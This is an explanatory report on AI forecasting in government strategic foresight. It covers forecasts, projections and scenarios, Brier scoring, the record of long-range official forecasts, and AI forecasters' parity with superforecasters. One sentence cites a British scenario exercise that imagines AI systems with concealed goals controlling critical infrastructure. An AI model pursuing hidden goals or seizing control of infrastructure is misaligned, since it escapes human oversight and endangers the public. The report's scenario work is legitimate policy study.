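# Using AI forecasting in government strategic foresight: methods, risks and human control

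## What strategic foresight is and how governments use AI in it

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions taken now. Governments use it for decisions whose effects last longer than a parliamentary term, such as where to build power lines or how to fund pensions. Officials look for early signs of change, describe different ways the world might develop, and check whether a plan would work in each. Many now use AI for parts of this work, mostly general-purpose language models like those behind ChatGPT. A few companies also sell AI systems that estimate the probability of future events, and at least one government has been a customer. Whether using AI in these ways improves policy depends on how well the systems forecast and on whether the people accountable for decisions still make them.

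### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

One example is Sweden's demand for electricity in 2045. The country uses about 136 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2026, and its officials have published several figures for later decades that look alike but mean different things.

A forecast states how likely a defined event or value is by a stated date. For example, "There is a 20% probability that Sweden will use more than 300 TWh in 2045" is a forecast (the 20% is invented). The Swedish Energy Agency, Energimyndigheten, issues forecasts only for the near term. Its *Kortsiktsprognos sommar 2026 i korthet* (2026) covers five years from a base year of 2024, and the finance ministry uses it to predict tax revenue. The agency's *Data from the Short-Term Forecast* defines a forecast as the most likely outcome. This definition is looser because it doesn't require saying how likely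 that outcome is.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. The agency's "decided policy" case is also a projection, although the agency classes it as a scenario. According to Energimyndigheten's *Uppdatering av långsiktiga scenarier* (2026), the case assumes that the energy and climate policies Sweden had already adopted stay in force until 2060. The calculation is useful even if nobody believes this will happen, and Sweden relies on it when it reports on climate to the European Commission. For the 2026 update, the agency changed its assumptions to weaker industrial growth, new nuclear power from 2035 and no tax relief for renewable fuels. Demand in the new base case then fell short of the roughly 350 TWh reached in the earlier case. The earlier projection isn't wrong because of this, since it was based on different assumptions.

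A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future that planners use to test plans, not a prediction. Sweden's state grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, published four scenarios in its *Långsiktig marknadsanalys 2026* in June 2026. Electricity demand across the four ranges from 186 to 290 TWh in 2040 and from 192 to 333 TWh in 2050. Linear interpolation gives a range of roughly 190 to 310 TWh for 2045. Hydrogen production and data centres account for about three-fifths of the spread in 2050. Hydrogen production uses 9 TWh in the lowest scenario and 65 TWh in the highest, while data centres use 9 and 41 TWh. A handful of steel and hydrogen projects in the far north could shift the national total by themselves.

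The Swedish parliament has also set a target, which requires planners to prepare the power system to meet demand of at least 300 TWh in 2045. Viktoria Neimane, the operator's head of system strategy, writes in the foreword that this target is meant to create the conditions for the green transition and does not specify how much electricity Swedes will use. She then calls the demand in the scenarios "forecast" demand (*prognostiserade*) and notes that it is below 300 TWh. Fourteen pages later, the analysis states that scenarios are not forecasts. A minister's office in a hurry is even more likely to confuse the two than the people who built the scenarios.

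The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British civil service's foresight manual, gives one reason to use foresight rather than simply forecast. Most forecasting models extend historical trends and assume that the whole system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable as the world changes. Foresight allows for change in the system itself. For example, a forecast of Swedish demand in 2045 based only on past consumption would not account for a steel industry that runs on hydrogen.

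The other difficulty is the horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning whether it was right. The finance ministry's horizon is a few years at most, but a forecast for 2045 has a horizon of nearly two decades. By then, engineers will long since have built the power lines, if they build them at all.

### From a question to a decision

The British manual organises foresight work around three questions: what is changing, what that means for our futures, and what to do now. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* divides it into five steps. The order of the work hardly varies in practice.

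The team first frames the exercise by agreeing on a scoping question, which sets the breadth of the subject, how far ahead to look and how much of the policy process the exercise will feed. The manual's example is a choice between the future of the car, of transport and of mobility; a team that picks the car will probably miss changes in how people get around without one. In the Swedish case, "Which grid would serve us tolerably at any plausible level of demand?" is a better question for foresight than "How much electricity will we use in 2045?", which can be answered with a number. Svenska kraftnät made a similar framing choice when it included only the grid reinforcements it had already committed to, because the purpose was to find out what else the country needs.

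Scanning is the systematic search for trends and for weak signals, the early and ambiguous signs of change. Teams interview insiders or run a Delphi exercise, in which a panel of experts answers several rounds of questionnaires. The grid operator Svenska kraftnät surveyed the industry and studied its own queue of applications for grid connections. The signals in 2026 were mixed. The research body Energiforsk wrote in *Så får industrin tillräckligt med el till 2045* (2026) that the expected wave of electrification had not yet taken off and that companies had delayed or reconsidered several large projects. Svenska kraftnät, however, noticed that data centres had moved into some places where industrial plans had collapsed.

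To turn signals into scenarios, a team picks critical uncertainties, the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, and draws an axis between the extremes of each. Svenska kraftnät used two axes, the pace of electrification and the share of renewable power. It then used an optimisation model to find the cheapest mix of power stations for each scenario and simulated the result over 44 years of weather data. Exercises on subjects that are harder to measure rely more on written description. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from June 2026, combines six critical uncertainties into five descriptions of what AI might be like in 2030. They range from a "slow burn" to a world in which AI systems with concealed goals control critical infrastructure.

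Next the team tests its plans against every scenario. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists questions British officials should ask, including whether the plan still works, where it fails, and what a department would have to monitor to know which future was arriving. In the Swedish test, which was numerical, Svenska kraftnät added 500 megawatts of capacity at each of the main bottlenecks in the grid and found that the benefit was generally high through to 2050. It also found that the scenarios with high demand would have a considerable number of hours without enough power if hydrogen producers did not cut their consumption when prices rose.

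By the British manual's estimates, a team of 4 to 16 people can test a policy in a day if they have ready-made scenarios, but writing new ones takes 10 to 20 people several weeks.

Someone then has to decide what to do. Backcasting can help with this. The team chooses a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. But no step in the process produces a decision by itself, and according to the manual, it is hard to prove afterwards that an exercise changed one. The manual recommends involving decision-makers from the start instead of handing them a report at the end.

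### Who does the work

In Britain, a central team in the Government Office for Science trains civil servants, from new entrants to senior leaders. It also supports a network of officials across departments, according to the office's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*. In Sweden, the agencies responsible for energy also carry out foresight on it. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which in 2025 published an AI-assisted study of humanoid robots up to the 2040s. In the United Arab Emirates, the Dubai Future Foundation runs a network of foresight practitioners, and the government announced in 2025 that an AI system would advise its cabinet.

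The OECD, an international organization of mostly rich democracies, has a Strategic Foresight Unit and convenes a Government Foresight Community of public-sector practitioners. The World Economic Forum, a non-governmental organization, runs a similar network that includes companies.

### How to score a probability

Scenarios cannot be scored for accuracy. If Sweden uses 260 TWh in 2050, that will not prove any of the four scenarios right or wrong. Scoring rules still matter because most of the evidence about AI in this field concerns forecasts, which can be scored.

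A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0 to 100%, and defines the event precisely enough that everyone will later agree on whether it happened. A single outcome almost never proves a forecaster wrong, because events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so judging a forecaster takes many questions. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen.

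The usual overall measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, since (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so that is a natural baseline for knowing nothing.

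The error is squared so that forecasters cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. For an event with a true chance of 80%, a forecaster who says 80% should expect a score of 0.16, while one who rounds up to 100% should expect 0.20.

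Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because easy questions give everybody low scores. A well-calibrated forecaster can also be useless to whoever buys the forecasts. If a drought comes one year in five, a forecaster who says 20% every year is perfectly calibrated but never tells the minister in which years a drought is more likely.

### What foresight practitioners do with AI

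The best picture of current practice comes from a mid-2025 survey of 167 practitioners in 55 countries, which the OECD and the World Economic Forum published as *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). The respondents came from government, business, universities and civil society, and two-thirds of them already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% applied it to trend analysis, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning. Forecasting was much less common. Even in civil society organisations, which tended to do more of it than others, only 33% of users reported predictive modelling or forecasting.

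Practitioners use AI mainly for the parts of foresight that are not scored, such as writing scenarios. A language model's good results in forecasting contests are therefore only weak evidence that it can write useful ones.

The survey distinguishes three levels of integration. Most respondents are at the level of analysis, where AI gathers and summarises material and a human expert does the rest. They estimate that this speeds up their work by about 10 to 15%. Some go further and have the model suggest scenarios from uploaded data or criticise drafts that people have written. Full integration, in which purpose-built tools or AI agents automatically collect signals and documents at several stages of the process, is very rare. About half of all respondents rely on off-the-shelf products, most commonly Microsoft's Copilot.

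Respondents' most common reservation was about the quality and trustworthiness of the output (30%), which they described as unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 12% complained that they could not see the sources or the reasoning, so they ended up checking the output instead of thinking. Bias concerned 10%, particularly the weight of English-language, Western and historical material. Another objection was that a model trained on existing text may be poor at spotting the improbable breaks with the past that foresight exercises are supposed to catch. Some also feared that practitioners would lose their skills.

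Only 27% of the practitioners already using AI said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it. Among officials, 53% agreed that they had the relevant skills, compared with 93% of their private-sector counterparts.

The 27% amounts to about 30 people, and all the survey's respondents came from three professional networks. They already care about foresight, so their answers are weak evidence about ordinary ministries. The survey also collected opinions rather than comparing scenarios that teams wrote with AI against scenarios they wrote without it. The models that respondents found shallow in mid-2025 are now well over a year old.

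### How far governments have gone

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 13 of 36 OECD countries (36%) use AI to support policymaking. More countries use it for internal processes (86%) and public services (75%). The share using it for policymaking has barely changed since 2023, when it was 11 of 33 countries (33%), while the share using it for internal processes rose from 70%.

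The OECD's explanation is that administrative tasks such as sorting documents have a regular structure, whereas policy work involves higher stakes, contestable judgements and data that departments find hard to share. That seems broadly right, but the count is rough. It leaves out the United States and Germany, which did not take part, and the 2025 data only run to the end of 2024. "Policymaking" is also a broad category. The OECD's example is Parlex, a British tool that finds what members of parliament have said on a subject, which is useful to ministers but is not foresight. The number of countries using AI for foresight could therefore be well below 13. Only 10 of the 36 countries measure the impact of any of their AI uses.

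Less is known about governments that buy forecasts. AI forecasters are systems built from language models that search for evidence, reason about a question and give a probability. AFP reported in October 2026 that one supplier, the London company Mantic, has worked for the British government, but named no department, question or price (published in The Straits Times as *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane says some customers already use its forecasts in trading decisions, and a founder of its rival Preseen says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers.

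When Mantic introduced itself in August 2025, UKTN's *AI startup that predicts world events emerges from stealth* (2025) gave the sample question of whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz before 2027. By June 2026 the strait had closed, and the Swedish Energy Agency had to account for the war in its five-year forecast. The agency assumed that negotiations would end the conflict during 2026. It also modelled an alternative scenario in which the crisis lasted into 2028 and Swedish energy use in 2027 was 2% lower. It did not assign a probability to either scenario. An AI forecaster could estimate these probabilities and update them daily.

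### Support for judgment, or better than judgment

María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that AI should play a supporting role in foresight. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) introduces the term "responsible computational foresight" for using AI and simulation to help policymakers explore futures under conditions such as transparency, public participation and fairness to future generations. Pérez-Ortiz argues that a prediction discourages people from shaping the future because it presents one outcome as fixed. The paper also argues that policy involves values and bargaining, which are hard to quantify, while AI does best in settings with fixed rules, such as Go. It therefore recommends that policymakers keep the means to question a model's data, contradict its conclusions and run alternatives. Without them, policymakers risk "Garbage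 In, Gospel Out", Pérez-Ortiz's term for treating a model's output as truth even when its data is poor.

Part of this is now out of date. In 2024 Pérez-Ortiz wrote that language models approached human forecasters without surpassing them, and that AI lacked common sense and reasoning. AFP now describes AI systems as on a par with the best superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. But the claim about who should choose does not depend on AI being weak. Even a perfect forecaster would have no standing to decide how much Swedes should pay for a grid they may not need. The paper's main gap is that, as a position paper, it does not test whether officials who can contest a model actually do so.

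Forecasting companies expect a more drastic change. Dan Schwarz, co-founder of FutureSearch, told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that by 2030 today's decision-making will look like "complete Stone Age thinking". On this view, unaided judgment is worse than judgment supported by AI. The systems can estimate many connected events at once, such as a war and the price of oil, and let users check the assumptions against each other. Shevlane adds that they can now also come up with the questions. The companies have won contests, and a founder of Preseen used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on a prediction market. However, the companies sell forecasts, so they have a commercial interest in promoting them. Their successes also come from questions that resolve within weeks or months, soon enough for a trader to profit from being right, whereas a minister who relies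 on a forecast about 2045 will have retired before it can be checked.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, at least until someone has to act on a forecast. Suppose an AI forecaster with an excellent record gave Swedish electricity demand a 10% chance of reaching 300 TWh by 2045. Two ministers could both read that forecast correctly, yet one could take it as grounds for lowering the target and the other as grounds for subsidies to reach it. Svenska kraftnät allows for both responses, suggesting that market forces may need help and that politicians may revisit the premises behind the target.

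## How accurate official long-range forecasts have been

Governments and international bodies have published figures for 10 to 40 years ahead since at least the 1950s, and many of the target years have passed, so their accuracy can be checked. AI forecasters are only a few years old and have no record on questions as distant as Swedish electricity demand in 2045. To be worth using at long range, AI has to beat the official record, and much of its information about the distant future comes from the same official documents.

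Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often difficult to score, especially at long range. The four series that follow are easier to score than most because solar panels, births, money and people can be counted.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA) advises governments, mostly of rich countries, on energy, and planners around the world use the scenarios in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The central scenario in the 2010 edition, which counted existing policies and recently announced ones, projected 197 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels worldwide in 2025 and 406 GW in 2035. The actual total at the end of 2025 was about 2,800 GW, according to IEA data in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). That is 14 times the projection. The world added over 600 GW in 2025 alone,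 more than the total the IEA had projected for 2035.

Later editions projected more capacity, but their figures were still far too low. The 2012 edition projected just over 600 GW in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035*. The agency later projected 930 GW for 2040, according to PV Tech's *Solar and wind to help renewables to world energy top slot*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the agency's central scenario that year showed yearly installations falling to 90 GW by 2035, although the world had already installed 97 GW in 2017.

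The energy researcher Koomey described in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match what the industry had just built, then assumed that installations would stay near that level. The IEA had reason to be cautious. In its 2019 commentary *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, it pointed out that China had driven most of the growth and asked how long this could continue.

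In pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland describe a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022. The projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but mostly too low for solar power, even in ambitious scenarios. The three researchers are not neutral, because they favour an energy system that runs entirely on renewables, but anyone can check the published figures.

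The agency no longer revises its forecasts only upward. Gabbatiss (2022) calculated in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* that it had raised its forecast of renewable growth by 76% in two years. Then in October 2025 it cut expected growth to 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 GW, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* (2025). But it still forecasts roughly flat yearly additions of solar. In the 2025 Outlook's scenario for current policies, they stall at around their 2024 level, pv magazine reported. In November 2026 the agency forecast 3,600 GW of new solar for 2026 to 2031, according to PV Tech, which averages 600 GW a year and is roughly flat again.

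### Births in Japan

Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projects the country's population about every five years, and pension planners rely on its medium variant. The most important assumption is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself.

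| Year of projection | Long-run fertility in the medium variant | Actual fertility that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 1992 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| 1997 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| 2002 | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| 2006 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 2012 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 2017 | 1.44 | 1.43 |
| 2023 | 1.36 | 1.20 |

In each projection from 1986 to 2002, the institute expected fertility to recover, though less strongly than it had expected in the previous one. The 1986 projection put the fertility rate at 2.00 children per woman in 2025, but the actual rate in 2024 was 1.15.

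The 2006 edition was the one exception to this pattern of overestimates. The institute no longer assumed a substantial recovery and expected the fertility rate to dip to 1.21 in 2013, but it rose to 1.43. In 2023 the institute again assumed a recovery, and fertility fell further. Japan recorded about 686,000 births in 2024, a number the institute had not expected until around 2039.

These errors affected policy. In June 2004 the Japanese parliament passed a pension reform that assumed a fertility rate of 1.39 children per woman. Within a week the health ministry announced that the 2003 rate had been 1.29.

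### Growth and budgets

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, budget balances were worse than governments had forecast by 0.2% of GDP after one year, 0.8% after two and 1.5% after three. Economic growth fell short by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. These averages show a bias towards optimism, because a good forecaster's errors would average out to about zero even at longer horizons, where larger errors are normal.

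Three years is a short horizon for strategic foresight, and the study's one longer-range forecast was less accurate. In 2001 the White House forecast budget surpluses totaling nearly $5 trillion over the next ten years, which helped persuade Congress to cut taxes and raise spending. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were on average too pessimistic about their budgets. Many of the European series cover only 2001 to 2009, so the financial crisis, which nearly every forecaster missed, heavily affects the averages. The general optimism is probably real, because earlier studies that Frankel cites also found it in the 1980s and 1990s, but 1.8 points may overstate what to expect in an ordinary decade.

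A small bias in a growth forecast compounds over the long term into a large error in the forecast size of the economy. If a government forecasts growth of 2% a year, it expects the economy to be 1.64 times its original size after 25 years (1.02²⁵). If growth is actually 1.5% a year, the economy will be 1.45 times its original size (1.015²⁵), and the forecast will be 13% too high. If the government has promised pensions that would cost 10% of GDP in the forecast economy, the same pensions will cost 11.3% of actual GDP.

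Random errors add up more slowly than a constant bias. If growth misses the forecast by about 2 points a year in either direction, and the misses are independent, the total error after 25 years is typically around 10% (2 × √25). A constant bias of half a point a year, though only a quarter as large, adds up to about 12.5% (0.5 × 25).

### World population

In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000, about 2% above its current estimate of about 6.17 billion for that year. Its 1963 projection of 6.13 billion was slightly too low, and its 1968 projection of 6.49 billion was about 5% too high. A 1980 forecast quoted by Open Philanthropy was 6.35 billion. This is a good record, because the population more than doubled between 1958 and 2000 and nobody could have got this close by assuming little change.

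Population forecasts have been accurate partly because most of the people who will have children in the next 20 years are already alive, and death rates usually change slowly. The method also looks more accurate when judged by the world total, because errors for individual countries partly cancel out.

The UN's longer-range projections have had some of the same trouble as Japan's. In 2015 the UN projected a world population of 11.2 billion in 2100. By 2024 it had lowered that projection to 10.2 billion, largely because fertility had fallen faster than it expected in several large countries.

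### Why the errors run in one direction

All forecasters extend something from the past, and the result depends on what they extend. The IEA in effect extended the number of panels installed per year, but it could have extended the growth rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. At that rate, the 15 GW of panels in 2008 would have become about 6,200 GW by 2025, a little over twice the true figure. This calculation uses a few years of hindsight, but a forecast that is too high by a factor of two is much better than one that is too low by a factor of 14. Continuing to extend the curve would still be a poor plan. The same paper's extrapolation has solar supplying 20% of the world's energy in 2027, which will not happen. The extrapolation was meant only to show what continued growth would mean, and production is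 more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, according to the paper.

Japan's fertility projections had a different fault. The institute kept assuming that women were only postponing births and would catch up later. For two decades, its projections would have been more accurate if it had extended the decline. The political scientist William Ascher named this kind of error "assumption drag" in *Forecasting* (1978), a study of several decades of American forecasts. He found that core assumptions affected accuracy more than the sophistication of the method did, and that forecasters often kept an assumption after the evidence contradicted it.

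*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that academic and professional studies of solar power generally assumed deployment would slow down, because the sun doesn't always shine and storing electricity was expensive. That assumption was sensible in 2005, but it stayed in the models after storage got cheaper.

*Why solar keeps being underestimated*, a researcher's guest post for Carbon Brief, shows that Greenpeace's solar projections were too low, as the IEA's were. Greenpeace wanted solar to succeed, so an attachment to fossil fuels may not explain the IEA's misses.

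Political incentives explain some of the errors in budget forecasts. A finance minister who expects high growth can avoid cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel found that official forecasts were too optimistic in both booms and recessions, and most of all in booms. Extending the recent trend could explain the optimism in booms, but it would have made forecasts too gloomy in recessions. Forecasters expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly, which is hard to explain without some wishful thinking.

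The effect was stronger in euro countries, which must keep their deficits below 3% of GDP under the Stability and Growth Pact. These countries overestimated their budget balance three years ahead by about 0.5% of GDP for every percentage point that output was above trend, compared with about 0.3% across the whole sample. Frankel thinks governments met the rule by adjusting their forecasts when they should have adjusted their budgets. The rule gives them a clear incentive to do this, but euro countries differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that they did.

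The last cause is that planners often receive a single central figure without a range, which affects how people use a forecast more than how forecasters make it. Japan's institute does publish high and low variants, but it attaches no probabilities to them, and pension planners use the medium one. The range was also too narrow. The low variant of 1997 had fertility settling at 1.38, but by 2005 it was 1.26. The IEA's three scenarios from 2010 ran from 242 to 748 GW of solar in 2035, but these figures aren't a forecast range because nobody had estimated how likely the outcome was to fall between them.

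Forecasters can do better by publishing probability ranges. The 2017 paper on experience curves gave ranges for solar panel prices that should contain the outcome 68, 87 and 95% of the time. The UN now publishes probability ranges for population too. Planners can then check what a plan would cost if the outcome fell at either end of the range.

### What experts can foresee over 25 years

All of these series come from institutions, which follow set routines and sometimes face pressure to please ministers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, tested how well individual experts forecast without those pressures. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a total of 47 anonymous forecasters for the probability of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended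 in 2022.

One set of questions asked whether particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with at least one test explosion. The other set, which only the 1997 group answered, asked whether borders would change or regions break away. For each set, the researchers compared specialists in the subject with well-educated people from other fields, and compared both groups with two simple rules. The first predicts that nothing will change. The second gives every question the average rate at which such changes later happened. This is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known that rate at the time.

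The Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts were as follows (lower is better):

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Average rate, known in hindsight | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons showed foresight. On average they gave a 72% probability to the cases in which a country did go nuclear within 25 years, and 9% to the cases in which it didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists, so they weren't just raising more alarms. But at five years they did no better than the simple rules, because so little had happened by then.

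Expertise didn't help with forecasts about borders, where specialists and non-specialists alike beat the simple rules by a modest margin. These forecasts got worse with time about 2.5 times as fast as those about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues also found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

Forecasters in both groups had trouble with compounding. If an event has a constant and independent chance f in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 10% risk over five years therefore becomes 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this formula requires. Nuclear weapons specialists came closest.

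The evidence is thin, as the researchers stress. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of 10 points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The nuclear result rests on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. In Tetlock's earlier work on forecasts up to five years ahead, experts struggled to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. The study does refute the claim that nobody can foresee anything in world politics 25 years ahead, but it gives a ministry little reason to trust a forecast of GDP in 2050.

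### The defence that projections are not predictions

Official bodies can answer much of this criticism by saying that their projections are not forecasts. The IEA took this position when it released its 2018 Outlook, insisting that it only explores different possible futures, according to pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018), which added that policymakers would use the report as a guide anyway. The defence is partly right, because a low figure for solar isn't a mistake if governments adopt stronger policies than the projection assumed. Sometimes the figure also changes what people do, as when a road traffic forecast leads to a new road that fills up.

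But another IEA scenario from 2010 makes it possible to test whether policy explains the gap. It assumed that governments would do whatever was necessary for a good chance of limiting warming to 2°C, and it projected 138 GW of solar in 2020 and 485 GW in 2030, which implies roughly 310 GW in 2025. Actual capacity in 2025 was nine times that, even though climate policies were weaker than the scenario assumed, so the error must lie mainly in the agency's beliefs about the technology. The direction of the errors also supports this conclusion. If the projections had been wrong only because governments changed course, they should have been too high in some years and too low in others, but for more than a decade they were consistently too low.

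Evidence on budgets supports the argument that independent agencies are less biased than ministries. Frankel cites research in which the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve forecast the American economy more accurately than the White House's budget office did. In Chile, where panels of independent experts estimate trend growth and the long-run price of copper, official forecasts showed no optimistic bias. Growth forecasts made one year ahead were 0.8 percentage points too low. But the study's figures for Chile go back to 1977, long before the reforms of 2000, so the reforms can't fully explain this result. Other governments have also adopted independent forecasting, including Britain, which gave its budget forecasts to an independent office in 2010.

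Independence removes only the political incentive for optimism, though. Japan's demographers faced no electoral pressure, yet their assumptions lagged behind actual trends for 16 years. A government that assigns its forecasts to an independent body can expect less wishful thinking but about as much trouble with outdated assumptions.

### What an AI trained on official data would inherit

"Official data" can mean outcomes, such as how many solar panels the world installed, or it can mean official forecasts. A model trained on outcomes would pick up different faults from one trained on forecasts.

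A statistical model fitted to outcomes is not influenced by written claims that solar growth must slow down. It could fit both flat installations and steady percentage growth to data from the 1990s, select whichever would have better predicted the following decade, and so avoid the IEA's error. But it would still have to extend some trend. Fitted to Japanese births up to 2005, it would probably have projected further decline and missed the rise that followed, as the institute did.

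A language model learns from official forecasts, including successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* that describe solar levelling off. Its training data probably also includes criticism of those forecasts, so it may well identify this particular series as too low. It is more likely to repeat an outdated assumption from a series that nobody has criticised yet, because nothing in the text shows that the assumption is out of date. The model's training also stops at some date, which causes some assumption drag unless it searches for newer evidence. But it can revise its assumptions every day if asked, whereas the Japanese institute revises its own about every five years.

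An AI model has no electoral incentive to be optimistic, but it will reproduce political optimism if officials use their own growth forecasts as inputs. This bias is the easiest fault to correct because it is so regular. Anyone with the past forecasts and outcomes can calculate the average error at each horizon and subtract it from new forecasts. The correction doesn't require AI, and ministries have long been able to make it in a spreadsheet.

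The missing range is harder to fix. An AI forecaster routinely gives probabilities, so planners would at least see some statement of uncertainty. But it would need many 25-year forecasts that have already come due to learn how wide a 25-year range should be. Even the UN's world projections, which began in 1951, allow only three full 25-year periods that don't overlap.

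## How accurate AI forecasters are, and over what period

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters of 2026 are about as accurate as the best human ones. Nobody knows how accurate they are 5 to 30 years ahead, because the main public tests began only in 2024.

### How an AI forecaster answers a question

Most AI forecasters run on the same language models that the public uses. Their makers add a procedure for research and checking. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described in early 2026 how the company Cassi AI does this. Suppose a ministry asks Cassi's system whether Sweden will use more than 140 TWh of electricity in 2027 (an invented example). The system takes these steps:

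1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. Here it might ask how much electricity Sweden used last year, which data centres will open before 2027 and how much a cold winter adds.
2. The system searches the web and discards anything irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models read what is left and make forecasts. In the version that Bastani and colleagues described, these were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
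4. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. If the question comes from a prediction market, the system compares its forecast with the market price. When the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

A prediction market is a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, traders as a group put the chance at about 36%. The fifth step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

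A much simpler method tied with Cassi's entry at the time. xAI gave its Grok model the question, web search and a tool for running code, had it forecast eight times and averaged the results. Averaging helps because part of the error in each run is random and cancels out. But a mistaken assumption in the model will probably affect all eight runs.

Some developers also correct the final number. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that adds a statistical calibration step to its search and its reconciling model. The usual correction, logistic recalibration, works on the odds:

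ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. The developer chooses a and b to fit past questions. If a model's forecasts have been too close to 50%, b is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 1.3, a forecast of 80% becomes 86% and a forecast of 50% stays the same. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Cassi doesn't use the correction because it found that newer models are already well calibrated.

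The main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the company Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDFs to answer a single question. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch can produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

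### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The best-known comparison of AI with human forecasters is ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, under Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are dataset questions that a program generates from templates and public statistics, such as share prices or counts of armed clashes. The rest are market questions, taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

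In January 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected AI to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, four months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* identified systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy could no longer be distinguished from that of superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

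"Could no longer tell apart" means here only that the test found no clear difference in accuracy. The institute estimated that if the AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one it measured 41% of the time for Cassi, 16% and 15% for xAI's submissions, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. These results are compatible with equal skill but don't prove it, because a test with few questions will often miss a real difference.

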